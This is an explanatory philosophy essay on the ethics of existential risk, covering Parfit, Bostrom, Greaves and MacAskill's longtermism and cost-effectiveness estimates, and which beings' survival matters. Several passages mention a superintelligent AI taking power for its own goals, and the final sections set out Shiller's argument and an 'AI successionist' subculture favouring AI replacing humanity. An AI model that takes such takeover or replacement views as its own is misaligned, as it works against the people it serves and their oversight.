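# Future intelligent life and present human interests in the ethics of existential risk

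## The question and the concepts it needs

The ethics of existential risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with disasters large enough to end intelligent life on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Its central question is how much weight the continued existence of intelligent beings should have against the interests of people alive today. Most of these beings do not exist yet, and whether they ever will depends partly on what people do now. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, touched on this question, and Derek Parfit gave it its modern form in 1984. Since about 2000, a group of philosophers, many of them at Oxford, have argued that protecting the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do now. Their critics doubt that merely possible people can have such a claim on us, or that anyone can foresee such distant effects.

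### A choice between two gifts

Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give away. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses a 2020 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a life by distributing insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions costs about $4,000 on average. At that price, the donation would save two people, with about $2,000 left over. Real donors never learn whom their nets protected, but suppose this donor knows which two children the money would save, and that both will die this year without help.

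The donor could instead pay for work that makes extinction slightly less likely. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on the dangers of artificial superintelligence (AI systems far beyond human ability in virtually every domain) would reduce the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction by at least one in 100,000. If the reduction is proportional to the spending, $10,000 would reduce that chance by one in ten billion. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates, so the figure serves only to make the choice concrete.

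Philosophers usually compare a sure rescue with a tiny shift in probability by using expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which has an expected value of 100 lives and so ranks above saving one person for certain. For the donor, the nets have an expected value of two lives. Extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, so lowering its probability by one ten-billionth has an expected value of 0.8 lives. If only people alive today count, the nets have more than twice the expected value.

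The result reverses if extinction would also prevent more than about 12 billion future lives and each of those lives counts as much as a present one. Some 130 million children are born each year, so one more century at that rate would be enough. Nearly all the philosophical difficulty lies in whether future lives count as much as present ones and how far one can trust a probability of one in ten billion.

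### Parfit's three outcomes

In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) raised the same question without money or small probabilities. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before, but he asked which step down is larger. He thought most people would pick the first step, from peace to the war that kills 99%, and that step does add 99 times as many deaths as the second. Parfit believed that the second step, from 99% to everyone, was "very much greater".

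His reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were compressed into one day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Extinction would prevent the rest of that history, which could still happen if 1% of people survived and their descendants rebuilt civilisation.

Parfit named two groups who would accept his verdict for different reasons. Classical utilitarians believe that the sum of happiness is what matters, and extinction would prevent a vast amount of it; Sidgwick thought the destruction of mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a just world, and they expect the highest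 achievements in these to come in future centuries. Parfit's own example was ethics without religion, which he thought was young enough that high hopes for it were not irrational. He was not a classical utilitarian himself. Earlier in the book he argues that the best theory must value the quality of lives as well as their quantity, so his verdict does not depend on the view that more happy people are always better.

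Parfit guessed correctly how most other people would answer. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the public in Britain and the United States a version of his comparison. They replaced the nuclear war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the lesser case from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two steps was greater. Different groups read different versions, and the table gives the share in each who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was greater.

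| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The plain comparison | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors attribute these results to two habits. People focus on the immediate death and suffering, which is why more of them side with Parfit when the victims are zebras or when people are made sterile rather than killed (though the American rise for sterility was too small to be statistically significant). They also neglect what would have come afterwards, which is why a reminder changes some of their answers. This explains a good part of the disagreement with Parfit but surely not all of it. After the reminder, half of the British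 participants and most of the Americans still held that the first deaths made the bigger difference, and some of them may have thought about the lost future and given it less weight than he did. The last version is harder to interpret because it combines the claims that the future will be long, that it will be splendid and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Among 28 people already devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 agreed with Parfit on the plain wording.

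### What counts as an existential risk

Parfit wrote about the destruction of mankind. The later literature uses a wider term, "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he specified that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development.

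Bostrom arrived at the category of existential risk by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would fall outside the category because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and such events are terminal for many of their victims.

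Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why human extinction is a poor substitute for this definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. Extinction also need not be a disaster if our descendants evolve into a different species, or if other beings with the intelligence and sentience that make humans special take our place. Similarly, the Earth becoming uninhabitable need not be a disaster if people leave and flourish elsewhere. Some disasters that leave humans alive, however, seem about as bad as extinction. A war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently shrink the number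 of people the Earth can support.

In Parfit's middle outcome, a war kills 99% of people. This catastrophe is global but endurable if the survivors rebuild, and existential if they never can. Parfit's judgment that the step from 99% to 100% is so much worse therefore assumes that the survivors would recover.

For Bostrom, whether something is an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics has since ruled that out, but he still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans made, because those who ran it could not yet be sure. The term also depends on a value judgement, so calling a risk existential does not settle how much it matters. Bostrom grants that his account of extinction as a disaster assumes that it is not worse to be alive, and Greaves notes that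 it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all.

### Whose interests count, and in what way

"Present people" are those alive at the time of a decision, and "future people" are all who may live later. Both groups consist of beings with moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. A dog has moral status and a car does not, so someone may feed a dog for its own sake but repair a car for its owner's. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. Toby Ord writes of the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential", but in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

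Axiological claims concern which outcomes or options are better, while deontic claims concern what one ought to do. In many moral theories, the better option is not always the one a person ought to choose. It might be better overall if the donor's $10,000 went to reducing the risk of extinction, yet she might be free to spend it saving her own child, or have no right to give it because she had promised it to someone else. Greaves and MacAskill keep the two kinds of claim separate and give a further argument from "better" to "ought", so a critic can accept their account of which option is better and still deny that there is a duty to choose it.

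Two views about the value of outcomes recur in the debate. The total view holds that an outcome is better the larger its sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. An added happy life therefore makes the world better, and extinction is terrible chiefly because it prevents so many such lives. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The simplest version implies that nobody is worse off for never having been born, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people alive when it happens.

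### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that the future of intelligent life dominates present interests can mean three different things, and arguments for one often don't support another.

The most extreme meaning is absolute priority, under which no benefit to present people could justify even the smallest increase in existential risk. Their interests would count only in choosing between options with equal risk, and such ties would be rare because almost any large policy might slightly change the chance of extinction. Absolute priority would require rejecting a cure for malaria if it raised the risk by one part in a trillion. None of Parfit, Bostrom, Greaves or MacAskill defends this view.

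Greaves and MacAskill argue that the interests of future people, added together, usually outweigh those of present people. They give present and future lives equal weight, but there may be so many future lives that even a slight improvement in their prospects does more good in total. They call their position strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Those effects include how well later people live as well as whether they exist. The claim is comparative, and they say explicitly that benefits to people now are not small in absolute terms. The total does not always favour the future either. On the lowest of their three estimates of how many people are to come, a further search for dangerous asteroids does less good per dollar than bednets. They also allow that some acts, perhaps including torture, may be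 wrong whatever the gain, and they deny that their view would have justified the guillotine.

Related works limit the claim in similar ways. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley apply it to "many situations", not all. In an earlier thesis, which Greaves and Tarsney quote in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Nick Beckstead says that "what matters most (in expectation)" is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow over the coming millions of years or more. This wording allows other things to matter too.

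The mildest meaning is that the survival of intelligent life is one weighty reason among others, strong enough to change what governments and donors do but not presumed to outweigh the other reasons. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by both supporters and critics, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority ...", which is compatible with this meaning. A person can believe that and still send the $10,000 to the two children.

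This seems close to what most people think, though their answers depend on how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 ranked eight public issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be the highest priority.

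## The argument from the number of future lives

Parfit compared his three outcomes without estimating how many people a lost future would have contained. Later philosophers estimated that number and built an argument on it. They multiply the amount by which an action lowers the chance of catastrophe by the number of lives that the catastrophe would prevent. The product measures how much good the action does if four premises hold: a life counts for the same amount whenever it occurs, a very large number of lives may lie ahead, people alive now can change the chance that those lives come about, and the value of separate lives adds up. On the last premise, a thousand good lives contain a thousand times the good of one.

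### Speed against safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by arguing that each year before an advanced civilisation spreads through space means the loss of lives that could have existed. Stars are already burning, and almost none of their energy supports anyone. Such a civilisation could use that energy to sustain people living happy lives.

Bostrom estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros), and each could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second. By a typical estimate, a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. At a century per life, each century of delay would mean the loss of 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that a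 simulated mind could be a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than hastening settlement, even though, on these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second looks better than nearly anything a philanthropist could do. Policies can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the possible good, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This estimate can be reconstructed by assuming that the resources would support people at a steady rate for a billion years, so 1% of everything they could ever support equals ten million years'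 worth. The comparison doesn't depend on the number of stars, since a larger cosmos increases the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion. Someone can therefore reject 10³⁸ as fantasy and still accept that, on the total view, preventing extinction takes priority over settling space sooner.

Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians who hold the total view, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" reduces to "Minimize existential risk!" Utilitarians with a person-affecting view have to weigh speed against safety, because people alive today would die of old age during a long delay. He thinks many non-utilitarians should agree with him, even if they believe that friendship, character and beauty make a life good as well as happiness, as long as a significant part of that good adds up across lives.

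In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed how far the argument goes without space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, then has an expected value of 100 million lives. A far larger estimate, which allows for space settlement and minds running on computers, comes to at least 10⁵² lives. Bostrom gives that figure only a 1% chance of being correct and imagines lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values even this at a hundred billion times a billion lives. (His inputs actually yield a product ten billion times larger.)

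Bostrom writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would itself raise or lower existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. A reader could as easily take such results as a reason to distrust the multiplication behind them. Bostrom himself offers only a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. The rule, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He says the rule is not absolute, since there are other moral ends.

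In his thesis of the same year, Beckstead reached a similar conclusion from assumptions somewhat broader than those of total utilitarianism. He put the expected lifespan of civilisation at 10 billion years, so lowering a risk by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years. His conclusion concerns the whole path our descendants follow, so it also covers changes that make later centuries better or worse without affecting whether anyone survives.

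### A more exact thesis

Greaves and MacAskill gave the argument its most careful form in their 2021 working paper, which also became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The working paper's figures for risks, costs and spending date from 2021 or earlier. Its main thesis, axiological strong longtermism, concerns which options are better. It has two clauses, which apply to the most important decisions that people face today:

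- (i) Any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future.
- (ii) Any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill consider how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is eligible, and which career a person should choose. Benefits are improvements on a baseline in which the money or time achieves nothing, and the chooser estimates them from what she knows when she decides. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a century from now.

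If clause (i) is true, someone choosing between options can draw up a shortlist by looking only at the far future. But clause (i) could be true just because the same option happened to be best for both the near and the far future. Clause (ii) adds that most of the good lies in the far future.

Both clauses follow, with one small restriction, from a condition that Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio, which requires the best far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future to be many times the best near-future benefit. Suppose the most good anyone could do in the near future is 1 unit, and some harmless option does 10 units of good in the far future. The best option overall is then worth at least 10 units, and any option within 10% of it is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those 9 units can come from the near future, so at least 8 come from the far future, as clause (ii)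 requires. The same reasoning shows that a near-best option achieves at least 80% of the best possible far-future benefit, which is clause (i). However, clause (i) holds only if options that do net harm in the near future are excluded, since one of them might benefit the far future more than any harmless option could. Greaves and MacAskill consider this restriction innocuous.

The rest of Greaves and MacAskill's argument is largely empirical. They need to show that at least one option has far-future benefits that greatly exceed the good bednets do now, which is 0.025 lives saved per $100, at $4,000 a life. For the calculation, they provisionally assume the total view and rank options by expected value.

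The comparison leaves out any effects bed nets have on later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill concede that nets might also be the best way to help the far future, though they think this is unlikely. The special status of work against extinction is also disputed. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) answer "not in standard population models".

### How many lives may lie ahead

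Greaves and MacAskill begin with how long humanity may last. Our species has existed for more than 200,000 years, and other researchers infer from that record that we would last at least another 87,000 years on average if natural hazards were the only threat. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Humans are much better equipped to survive disasters than other mammals or their own ancestors were, so longer periods are also relevant. Mass extinctions occur once every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that technology also creates new dangers. They cite a 2019 United Nations projection that the world population will plateau at around 11 billion by 2100.

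These benchmarks differ enormously, but the argument uses the expected number of lives, which large possible futures affect much more than small ones. Suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, or 10¹⁴ lives in total. A 50% chance of no future at all would halve her estimate, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would raise it about a hundredfold.

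The highest possibilities involve people settling other planets, or conscious minds that run on computers. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*

| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
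| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

About 100 billion people have lived so far, so even the smallest of these futures contains a thousand times as many lives as the human past. The largest future that a person takes at all seriously outweighs the rest in any average across the scenarios. A one in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average.

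Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither space settlement nor digital minds will ever occur, since there is no known scientific obstacle to either. They therefore conclude, without assigning a probability to each scenario, that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. A one-in-a-thousand chance that biological humans settle the Solar System would be enough to reach that figure.

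Because some readers will distrust a conclusion that depends on small credences in speculative futures, the paper repeats every calculation with two lower estimates. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System without digital minds. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Thornley points out in his *Summary* of the paper that a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting for the Earth's remaining billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, is enough to yield 10¹⁴.

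### Effects that last

A long future gives people a reason to act only if they can predictably affect it. The effects of most acts become harder to foresee with time, until people can no longer expect one option to leave the world better than another. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and agree that it is true of some decisions.

Their reply depends on what they call persistent states, which are conditions of the world that can be expected to last for an extremely long time once they come about. Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one better than the other. If someone can now make the better one more likely, the expected benefit lasts as long as the states do.

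Extinction is the clearest case of a persistent state, because humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's survival as persistent, but the evidence for this is weaker. Survival lasts only if the risk of extinction in later centuries is low enough, and the benchmarks from fossils and geology are based on species that could not build weapons or engineer viruses.

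Control of the world by a superintelligent AI would be another persistent state. Such a system might take power to pursue its own goals, or an authoritarian ruler might use it to entrench an ideology and then hand it control. An AI can copy itself and does not age, so its rule could last as long as civilisation. The future population might be enormous whoever was in charge, but how well those people or digital minds lived would depend on who ruled.

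Greaves and MacAskill also reply to those who doubt every current proposal. A society could pay for research into better ones, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. A critic who rejects the argument on grounds of intractability would therefore also have to show that nothing useful will turn up later. That would be hard to show, but the reply relies on future governments heeding the research and not misusing the fund, and Greaves and MacAskill don't estimate how much either plan would achieve.

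### What $100 achieves

The paper compares bednets with three ways of protecting the far future.

The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining asteroids of that size would therefore lower the risk of extinction by one in 300 billion, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion.

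Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that the risk of an extinction-level pandemic within a century is between one in 600,000 and one in 50, depending on the method. Greaves and MacAskill average the results of the two methods that give the lowest estimates to get one in 22,000. If spending $250 billion on healthcare systems removed 1% of that risk, the chance of extinction would fall by about one in 2.2 million.

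*Artificial superintelligence.* They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives the one in 100,000 reduction in risk used in the donor's choice between nets and AI safety.

Dividing each reduction by its cost gives the effect of $100, and multiplying by the number of future lives gives the following results.

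| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 lives | 0.025 lives | 0.025 lives |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If 10¹⁸ or more lives are to come, all three do more good than nets. If 10¹⁴ are to come, asteroid detection does about 0.1% as much good as nets.

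Pandemic preparedness also falls slightly short of nets on that estimate, though Greaves and MacAskill chose cautious figures for it. Only AI safety still does better than nets, so on the estimate that avoids speculation about space and digital minds, the conclusion depends on the example with the least evidence.

In that example, if 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, spending $1 billion on reducing the risk of catastrophe does more good than spending it on nets if it lowers that risk by more than one in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the reduction is 4,000 times higher. They also describe a case in which spending on AI safety does less good than spending on nets. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

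Estimates differ even for asteroid detection, which has the best data. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, calculates that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost just under $1,800 per life saved if 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, which is less than bed nets cost per life saved. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply about $3.6 million. The estimates differ because Newberry treats one in 150 million as the chance of extinction and assumes that the search could remove all of it. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of an impact, then allow for impacts that would not cause extinction and for risk that the search could not remove. Their method is more consistent, since Newberry makes both deductions himself when he assesses past searches. For those past searches, Newberry's estimate is the less favourable one. Greaves and MacAskill use a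 cost of $71 million up to 2012, which makes the searches about twice as cost-effective as nets if 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, while Newberry uses a total of about $600 million, which makes them several times less cost-effective than nets.

Writers also repeat the largest numbers without the population estimate behind them. In the critical essay *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer quotes the figures of 300,000, 200 million and one trillion lives, but refers to tens of trillions of possible future people. If the future held that many people, asteroid and pandemic work would both do less good than bednets, and $100 for AI safety would save tens of lives.

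The AI figures are out of date. Greaves and MacAskill took the 0.1% risk as a cautious reading of expert estimates between 1% and 10%, including a median of 5% in a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers. They reported that only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a key focus, spending under $30 million a year on it, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. This neglect matters to their result because early money can go to the best projects. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term work. Their estimate of a trillion lives per $100 therefore cannot be used to measure what a donation achieves today.

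### Where the argument can fail

The argument can hardly do without its premise about time, which Greaves and colleagues state as the claim that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference, which counts well-being for less merely because it comes later, would defeat their argument. Bostrom, however, thought in 2003 that his conclusion could still hold with some discounting.

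The asteroid and pandemic examples also assume that it is good to add happy people to the world, and that future lives will on average be worth living. If the first assumption is false, the lives that extinction prevents are no loss, and if the second is false, preventing extinction might even do harm. The AI example depends less on these assumptions, because a large population may exist under either outcome. It depends more on whose lives count, since that population might consist almost entirely of digital minds.

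The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, argues that calculations of this kind leave out the risks that later generations will face, and so overstate how much future there is to save. Greaves and MacAskill themselves name the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case, along with our ignorance of distant effects and the use of expected value when probabilities are minute. In these calculations, many tiny chances of benefit add up to something larger than a child's life, but some philosophers deny that such sums settle what anyone ought to do.

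## Which beings' continued existence is at stake

The highest estimates of future lives count minds that run on computers, so they carry weight only if it matters whether such minds exist. Someone who hopes that intelligent life will continue may have any of four things in mind:

- the human species;
- rational agents, meaning beings able to reason, plan and respond to moral arguments, whatever their bodies are made of;
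- conscious beings, meaning those that have experiences and can therefore enjoy their lives or suffer;
- a civilisation, with its sciences, arts, institutions and knowledge of its own past.

People rarely have to choose between preserving the human species, its civilisation, beings that respond to moral arguments, and consciousness. If every human died tomorrow, the first three would disappear, as far as anyone knows, and consciousness would continue only in other animals. In some possible futures, however, one of the four survives without the others.

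### What "humanity" means

Writers on extinction use the word "humanity" for several of these things. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from the dictionary meaning, all living human beings taken together. She describes cases in which humans survive but most people would feel that humanity had not. In one, a catastrophe leaves too few people, perhaps one man and one woman, to ever rebuild the population, though they can feed themselves and have children. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed. The table shows what survives in these cases and in two futures without humans.

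| Case | Human species | Rational agents | Conscious beings | Civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few people survive and cannot rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A virus removes the ability to reason | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Each generation starts from scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelligent machines without consciousness replace humans | No | Yes | Only other animals | Arguably |
| Conscious machines with better lives replace humans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they inherit it |

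Humanity could also survive with every human living a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. The species, reason, consciousness and perhaps civilisation would continue, but extinction might be better for the people involved. Whatever people want to preserve, they presumably want it to continue in good condition.

Finneron-Burns concludes that "humanity" should mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they ran uploads (minds copied from human brains with their memories intact). Ord uses "humanity" more broadly, to include any new moral agents we give rise to. Greaves and MacAskill also use "human" broadly, so that a peaceful handover to beings of comparable moral status would not count as human extinction.

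Finneron-Burns also claims that if humans die out, it is no better for other intelligent life to continue than for there to be none. Her definition cannot establish this. She says that kinship with other humans matters to us, which would explain why people prefer a future of flourishing humans to one of flourishing machines. But for a galaxy of happy machines to be no better than an empty one, their happiness would have to count for nothing, and she gives no argument for that.

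### Intelligence without consciousness

Suppose that machines far more intelligent than any human spread across the galaxy, prove theorems, build cities and debate ethics, but experience nothing. Philosophers use the term "philosophical zombie" for a being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experiences. People who value intelligence in itself could consider this future a great success, but if only consciousness matters, it is worth no more than a lifeless planet. Because intelligent life would still exist, Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this case only if a future without experience counts as a drastic loss of potential.

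Most people who hold the total view would see no value in the zombies' lives, since beings that feel nothing seem to have no well-being to add. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that some theories of well-being imply otherwise. If a being's life goes well when its preferences are satisfied, and having a preference only means behaving in a goal-directed way, an unconscious machine could have an excellent life. Its designers could even make it prefer that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. That such a preference is so easy to satisfy is a reason to doubt the simple form of the theory, and many preference theorists exclude preferences they consider unreasonable.

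Researchers disagree about whether computers could be conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, most participants favoured the view that computers could in principle have subjective experience. Some imagined a conscious brain changing gradually into an artificial system, with no obvious point at which experience would stop. Others thought that experience might require biology. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues from idealism, the doctrine that reality is fundamentally mental, that any AI without a metabolism would have no experience, even if it seemed conscious. On this view, uploading a mind makes no sense, and the real danger of AI is that people will mistake imitations for real companions and neglect their own lives.

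If computers cannot be conscious, the largest estimates of the number of future lives are far too high for anyone who values conscious life. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would be less affected, since it does not depend on digital minds. An AI takeover would look worse, because the large digital population it might leave behind would not be conscious. If no humans remained either, the result would be about as bad as extinction.

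Uncertainty about machine consciousness is also a reason not to hurry. Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that waiting a few centuries for a better science of consciousness would lose far less value than mistakenly handing the world to machines that aren't conscious.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Now suppose that the machines are conscious and their lives are better than ours. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should let them take our place. His argument has four premises:

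1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love and happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings. Evolution favoured survival over well-being, which is why we age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly.
3. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
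4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.

Shiller concludes that, once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he leaves open whether it is a duty and does not want to bar anyone from having natural children. He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, which would end the suffering in nature.

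Shiller assumes the premises about technology and defends the one about future generations, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations, even though those who suffered would not have existed under a different climate policy. Someone could accept this but deny that we must make the future better, because harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller replies that if our choice determines who will exist, it cannot make any particular future person worse off. The rule against harm must then be a rule against choosing a population with lower well-being, and that rule also counts against choosing humans over happier successors. He adds that most large policies do some lasting harm, so a morality that ignored future benefits would forbid nearly all of them.

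This reasoning shows that it is hard to care about future harms and ignore future benefits. It does not show that the identity of the beneficiaries is irrelevant. Someone might want our descendants to live as well as possible and still object to having none. Shiller thinks that such attachment to our own species is a bias, and he answers three attempts to justify it:

- *Imperfection gives life depth.* He replies that designers could include obstacles and failings, and that humans are very unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery.
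- *Medicine and genetics could perfect humans instead.* He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch. Even perfect humans would still need far more food and space than artificial beings might.
- *Humans add to the diversity of the world.* Artificial beings could be more varied than we are, he answers, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

The last reply weakens his own conclusion. If some humans can remain without much reducing the successors' well-being, that well-being requires only that humans use few resources, not that they go extinct. How few depends on how scarce resources are, so the argument for replacement is weaker when resources are more plentiful.

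The assumption that designers can leave out human failings is also open to doubt. In a forum discussion of *The memetics of AI successionism*, one commenter summarized the objection as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". If engineers cannot reliably choose an AI's character, Shiller's argument does not support handing the world to the systems they actually build.

### The successionists

Similar views now have supporters outside academic philosophy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a growing subculture of "AI successionists", who regard AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. In September 2025, the market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox reports that when the former congressman Brad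 Carson told the symposium he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

Supporters of succession differ on what they want to preserve. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that machines could carry Earth-origin life and the human legacy beyond Earth. Two speakers suggested that AI-led missions could at least leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, which would preserve a record of human civilisation without anyone to enjoy it. Shiller's argument, by contrast, depends entirely on how good the successors' lives are. In another forum debate, *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a commenter argued that succession need not mean maximising intelligence or any other single quantity, and gave the example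 of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic.

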